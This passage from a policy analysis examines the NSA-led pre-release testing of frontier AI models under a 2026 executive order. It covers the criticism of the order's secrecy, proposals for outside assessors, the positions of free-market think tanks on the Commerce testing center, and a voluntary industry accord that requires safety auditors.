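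The framework doesn't cover open models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, noted that this seems to exclude the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most. The exclusion may matter less than it sounds, because the government can still download and test those models once they are public, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but it can't test them before release.

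Even the companies don't fully know the rules. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on September 9 that officials did not let people at the August meeting scan or photograph the document, so the firms are essentially working from memory. It also reported that the final copy had no process for reporting incidents to the public. Semafor found that people in the industry worried that firms left out of the briefing would stay out of the voluntary review because they knew too little about it.

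On August 27, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models." According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), "access" could mean using a model through the company's service, running a copy in a government facility, or receiving it for security testing. Kosiba did not say whether any developer had provided an unreleased model, and his remarks did not show that the review program was fully operating.

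### Would the NSA be a good lead agency?

Trump's order doesn't explain the choice of the NSA, but the agency's cyber expertise is an obvious reason. In Chomsky's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models*, Senator Mark Warner relayed an account from the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, of a controlled test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 got into almost all of the agency's cyber systems within several hours. A civilian center could build a practice network, but it could not test a model against the NSA's real ones. Without more detail, outsiders can't judge how difficult the test was or what the model was given at the start.

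The NSA also collects intelligence on foreign hackers and AI developers. In September 2026, NSA's *News & Highlights* (2026) carried a joint warning that Chinese companies were distilling American frontier models by training their own models on the outputs. An agency with this kind of information can design tests around what adversaries are doing.

Some of the secrecy also has a good reason. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) strongly criticizes the NSA's role but acknowledges that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect.

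Hickok's main objection is that almost nobody outside the government can check the NSA's judgment. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. Researchers and smaller companies can't find out where the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it consistently. Hickok contrasts this with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where regulators publish at least some criteria and courts or independent experts can eventually review the records. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute pointed out that a developer also can't refuse the label, even though it can refuse to hand over the model.

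Keeping the access framework secret is much harder to justify. Publishing the confidentiality terms and the criteria for trusted partners would not reveal which exploits the NSA can detect. Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling". ARI objected that a rulebook known only to technology companies could not protect the public. Representative Lori Trahan told Nolan that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

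Another difficulty is that the NSA wants to use these models as well as test them. Defense One, citing the *New York Times*, reported that the agency was experimenting with Mythos to test the defenses of American military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. This gives the NSA a strong reason to measure a model's abilities accurately, but it may also make the agency less willing to share what it learns, since adversaries can fix weaknesses that are made public.

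Relations with developers could suffer too. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax restrictions on some military uses of its models, and Anthropic sued. The NSA obtained exceptions and kept working with the company, so the dispute has not made cooperation impossible. Still, running a voluntary program is awkward for a department that is fighting one of the main participants in court.

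The most serious limitation may be the order's focus on cyber capabilities. A model that gave dangerous help with a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not cross the NSA's threshold. The framework's reference to "national security risks" could be broader, but the term is undefined. The order also doesn't give the NSA responsibility for classified biological and chemical tests, and the 2024 memorandum that asked other agencies to plan them is no longer in force.

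### An outside check on the NSA

Mingyan Liu's memo for the Federation of American Scientists, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026), makes the most specific proposal for fixing the order. Liu objects that the NSA's director has authority both to set the standard for a covered model and to decide which models meet it. Without outside validation, nobody else with the relevant expertise can catch a mistake.

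Liu would have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) as third-party assessors. The candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and centers run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have secure facilities, technical staff and defense contracts, and their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for trusted partners.

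This would improve on one agency checking its own work, but the assessors would be more independent of AI companies than of the Defense Department. An FFRDC must have a long-term strategic relationship with its sponsoring agency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*. That relationship is supposed to help it give objective advice, but here the sponsor would be the Defense Department, which is the NSA's parent department.

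The proposal would also leave the threshold classified, since NIST would publish criteria for the partners and not for the models. Liu acknowledges that an extra assessor would take time and money but considers this manageable. Time could be the bigger problem if the assessors had to finish within the 30-day access period.

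## Do market-oriented groups want any agency to lead?

Supporters of testing led by Commerce, Energy or the NSA mostly assume that the government should test frontier models. Free-market think tanks tend to ask first what the testing is for. They worry that a voluntary test will become an approval that companies need before releasing a product. Most are still closer to supporting the Commerce center than any other agency, but some want it to do much less than its supporters want.

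### Standards without the policy

The Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, sent the White House a comment on the AI Action Plan in March 2025. In that submission, *Comment on Request for Information*, Chilson and Smith (2025) proposed renaming AISI the AI Standards Institute, depoliticizing it and folding it back into NIST's general structure. They argued that a standards body suffers when its position leads it to make "controversial policy decisions better suited to elected officials".

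The worry makes sense for an agency like NIST, whose AI standards are mostly voluntary. Companies adopt the standards because they trust the people who wrote them, and they have reason to ignore a test if they suspect the testers want a particular result. The Institute for Progress also based its argument on this trust in NIST, and concluded that the center should do more national security work.

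Chilson and Smith did not say whether their renamed institute would keep testing unreleased models. They wanted regulation to depend on how people use AI, because they regard models as general-purpose software that poses no risk to consumers until someone applies it to a purpose. This approach works reasonably well for AI in medical devices or cars, which already have regulators. It works less well for a model that can plan a cyberattack, because someone misusing it won't seek a regulator's approval. They wanted the White House to run AI policy as a whole, with the Vice President leading and the office that reviews federal regulations weighing costs against benefits.

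The Commerce Department renamed the center three months later, putting "Standards" in the new name, but did not merge it into the rest of NIST. The department said that much of the same work would continue, according to FedScoop's *Kratsios*. It therefore did about half of what the comment asked, but this is not evidence that the comment influenced it.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, held a similar view. In July 2025 he told a technology industry audience that the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST and turned it into an agency for evaluating model safety. He wanted NIST to go "back to basics" by developing standards and the science of measuring AI models. He said companies could then "do all the evals that they ever imagined", according to FedScoop.

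The Action Plan, which the White House had published the day before, called for the center to build national security evaluations, so Kratsios was describing a narrower role for NIST than his own administration had just ordered. His division of labor suits the industry-specific evaluations he went on to discuss, but it would not work for nuclear weapons, where the test questions are classified. If the center's senior officials report to him, as was later planned, he could end up supervising the kind of work he wanted NIST to leave to industry.

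### What R Street would accept

The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that promotes free markets and limited government, has written more about NIST's role. Two of its teams commented separately on the Action Plan. The technology team pointed out that the Biden administration had created AISI without authorization from Congress. It wanted Congress to lead on AI safety questions, including AISI's powers, and to keep NIST's approach voluntary and flexible.

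The same team saw no need for "an entirely new regulatory superstructure". It preferred existing remedies such as product recalls, civil rights law, and rules against deceptive business practices. Most of these remedies apply after a product has caused harm, so they are poorly suited to a model that could help someone make a pathogen. The team also suggested that Congress consider a "learning period moratorium", which would limit new AI regulation at every level of government for a set time.

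The cybersecurity team differed from the other team more in subject than in principle, but it came closer to endorsing tests. In its own comment, the R Street Institute (2025) team proposed voluntary guidelines for open-source models that could include "rigorous pre-release testing", and it rejected licensing and certification requirements. It wanted NIST to set "risk tolerance parameters" for AI in security and CISA to write guidance for particular industries. It mentioned the NSA only as a partner in expanding the military's offensive cyber capabilities. The comment does not discuss AISI, so it is better evidence of what the team thought about voluntary testing than of who it thought should run it.

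R Street gave its clearest support for the Commerce center in September 2025. In *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, Thierer (2025) told a House subcommittee that NIST and CAISI "should oversee frontier model safety and security issues" and that Congress could give them more authority and funding. He did not say whether the added authority should include the power to demand a model from its developer. He was open to "light-touch" federal rules, such as transparency requirements or tailored liability.

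Thierer was arguing for overriding state AI laws when he said that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence that federal officials have. That is a good reason for a federal lead, but he did not compare the federal agencies. It is a weak reason for choosing Commerce, because Energy and the NSA have far more of the classified knowledge.

In October 2025 the R Street Institute (2025) filed another comment, on federal rules that hold back AI, and again preferred voluntary guidance from NIST and CISA to mandates. The comment did not mention CAISI or S. 2938, the Senate bill from the previous month that would make testing mandatory under the Department of Energy.

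One of the R Street Institute's arguments does apply to testing. FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal agencies, takes 6 to 18 months to authorize a system and is designed for systems that stay roughly the same. AI models change much faster, so R Street wanted reviewers to assess how a company develops its models and to monitor them afterwards, instead of approving a single version. A pre-deployment test also covers only one version, so an agency would have to repeat it as developers update their models. This is a good argument against relying on one test, but a single test is still useful if it reveals a serious danger before release.

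R Street still opposes anything more sweeping. *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism*, which Thierer and a colleague wrote for the institute in September 2026, attacks a bill to ban artificial superintelligence as a plan for comprehensive government control of AI.

### Two other answers from skeptics of regulation

Dean Ball, a policy writer who is also wary of regulation, wanted a stronger AISI. He wrote *On the US AI Safety Institute* for Hyperdimensional in early 2025, after a White House personnel memo suggested that agencies consider firing recently hired staff, which would have removed almost everyone at the institute. Ball argued that it should survive with more money and no regulatory powers, because measuring catastrophic risk is "obviously a government function". He cited documents in which OpenAI and Anthropic warned that their next models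 might cross the companies' own thresholds for biological or other weapons risks.

Ball also disagreed with the complaint that AISI was politicized. He knew of nothing it had published that he would call "woke", and thought that NIST, its parent agency, was the one preoccupied with subjects like bias and misinformation. If he was right, folding AISI into NIST's general structure would have made it more political. Hyperdimensional also proposed that AISI eventually publish tools to help others build their own evaluations, so that a hospital, for example, could check whether an AI system reliably updates health records before buying it.

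The Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), recommended keeping AISI but moving its focus to how models perform after release (Omaar 2025). Omaar argued that real-world risks depend on how people use a model, and that pre-release tests had not provided what regulators need to write good policy. Under her proposal, the institute would run national databases of AI incidents and vulnerabilities, modeled partly on the systems that track medical device failures and aviation accidents.

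Such databases would be useful for failures common enough to reveal a pattern. They are much less suited to weapons risks, where the first recorded incident could be a disaster. Developers also cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Omaar makes a good case for adding evaluation after release, but not for giving up testing before release.

### The objection to Executive Order 14409

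Trump's June 2026 order, with its voluntary early access and classified NSA benchmark, gave these groups something more specific to argue about. Christopher Koopman, the Abundance Institute's chief executive, wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." Companies also cannot contest the benchmark, and the order directs officials to inform developers of their assessments only "as appropriate".

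The label carries no penalty by itself, but it could make a company feel obliged to take the optional next step of handing over the model, especially if customers or investors learned of the label.

Other market-oriented groups were more pleased with the order but had some of the same worries:

- The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Taxpayer Watchdog Responds to New AI Executive Order* (2026) pointed out that it did not copy the approval process for new drugs.
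- The Competitive Enterprise Institute's Wayne Crews, in CEI's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, praised its rejection of licensing but saw hints of a growing government role in identifying frontier models and choosing trusted partners.
- Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics warned in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that voluntary review could become a de facto gatekeeping system that favors established companies.

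Within two weeks of the order, the government's restrictions on Mythos and Fable made these fears look more reasonable. Both models went offline worldwide for 18 days (Rasser, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026). Thierer told Politico that the government's vetting of advanced models was "not voluntary at all". In remarks the R Street Institute reposted as *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), he worried about "politically unfavored actors" having to withdraw models late on a Friday to satisfy people in an administration.

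The restrictions were export controls, not a use of the order's voluntary framework, so they are better evidence about how the administration behaves than about the order's text, but a company deciding whether to volunteer a model has to consider both. By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was calling the unpublished framework a de facto licensing system.

The R Street Institute also argued that delay harms security. In its *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* (2026), Ed Tarnowski wrote that banks, hospitals and utilities need the strongest models quickly to fix weaknesses before attackers find them. He cited a test by Aisle, a security startup, in which all eight models detected a software flaw that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos. One was a small open model that cost 11 cents per million tokens, the units of text that developers charge for.

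But Aisle gave the models the relevant code, and spotting a flaw there is much easier than finding one somewhere in a large program. The result weakens the case for holding a model back because it can recognize such flaws, though it does not show that cheap models can match Mythos at finding them unaided.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, supported CAISI, the Commerce center, mainly because the center cannot force companies to cooperate. In May 2026, before the order, the institute argued that the administration did not need coercive powers to vet models because CAISI already tested them with companies' voluntary cooperation. It cited a proposal by Ball and Kevin Frazier for companies to give CAISI access to models with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release.

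### Can measurement stay separate from policy?

Some of the technical work can be separated fairly cleanly from policy judgment. Chemists can score a model on a question set like DualChem, and the score should be the same whoever is president. But someone then has to decide what score is too dangerous, which depends on how much risk the public should bear for a useful product. R Street's cybersecurity team mixed the two when it asked NIST for parameters that would help agencies and companies gauge acceptable risk. Chilson and Smith would presumably leave at least some of those judgments to elected officials.

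Choosing what to measure can be political too. Measuring Communist Party talking points in Chinese models is not a neutral choice of subject, however carefully the center does it. When weapons tests are classified, outsiders also cannot tell whether an official based a judgment on the evidence or on policy.

A more realistic aim is to have one office measure and another decide. Biden's 2024 memorandum came close to this, while Trump's order gives both jobs to the NSA's director. The Abundance Institute's principle therefore seems to be a stronger argument against the NSA's role than against a Commerce center with no regulatory powers.

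But the Mythos and Fable decision suggests that separating testers from policymaking does not ensure that anyone will use their measurements. The testers were about as far from that decision as Chilson and Smith wanted, and the result was the intervention that Thierer objected to. Keeping testers out of policy may protect their reputation, but companies can still face decisions that ignore the tests.

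### Outside auditors

Private auditors could take over some of this checking. On September 29, 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a safety accord with Trump. On December 3, the companies agreed on its first deadlines with a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026). The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026), and there is no penalty for missing the date.

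Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January. The companies will therefore choose auditors before they have settled the standards those auditors might apply.

Another difficulty is whether the testing is independent. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objected that the accord lets companies define the scope of their own oversight. Just before the signing, the Federation of American Scientists argued in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims still rest on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. It proposed a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the auditors, though she has a stake in the answer because her firm sells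 this kind of assessment.

R Street does not appear to have responded to the auditor deadline in the days after it was set. Its earlier positions suggest that it would prefer a voluntary pledge to a license, and Thierer's 2025 criticism of AI audits was directed at state mandates. But his complaint about the Mythos and Fable episode was that companies could not treat this administration's requests as voluntary, and the same may be true of a pledge signed with the president.

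Auditors could not replace the most sensitive government tests without access to classified material, but they could check whether a company had followed its own safety procedures.
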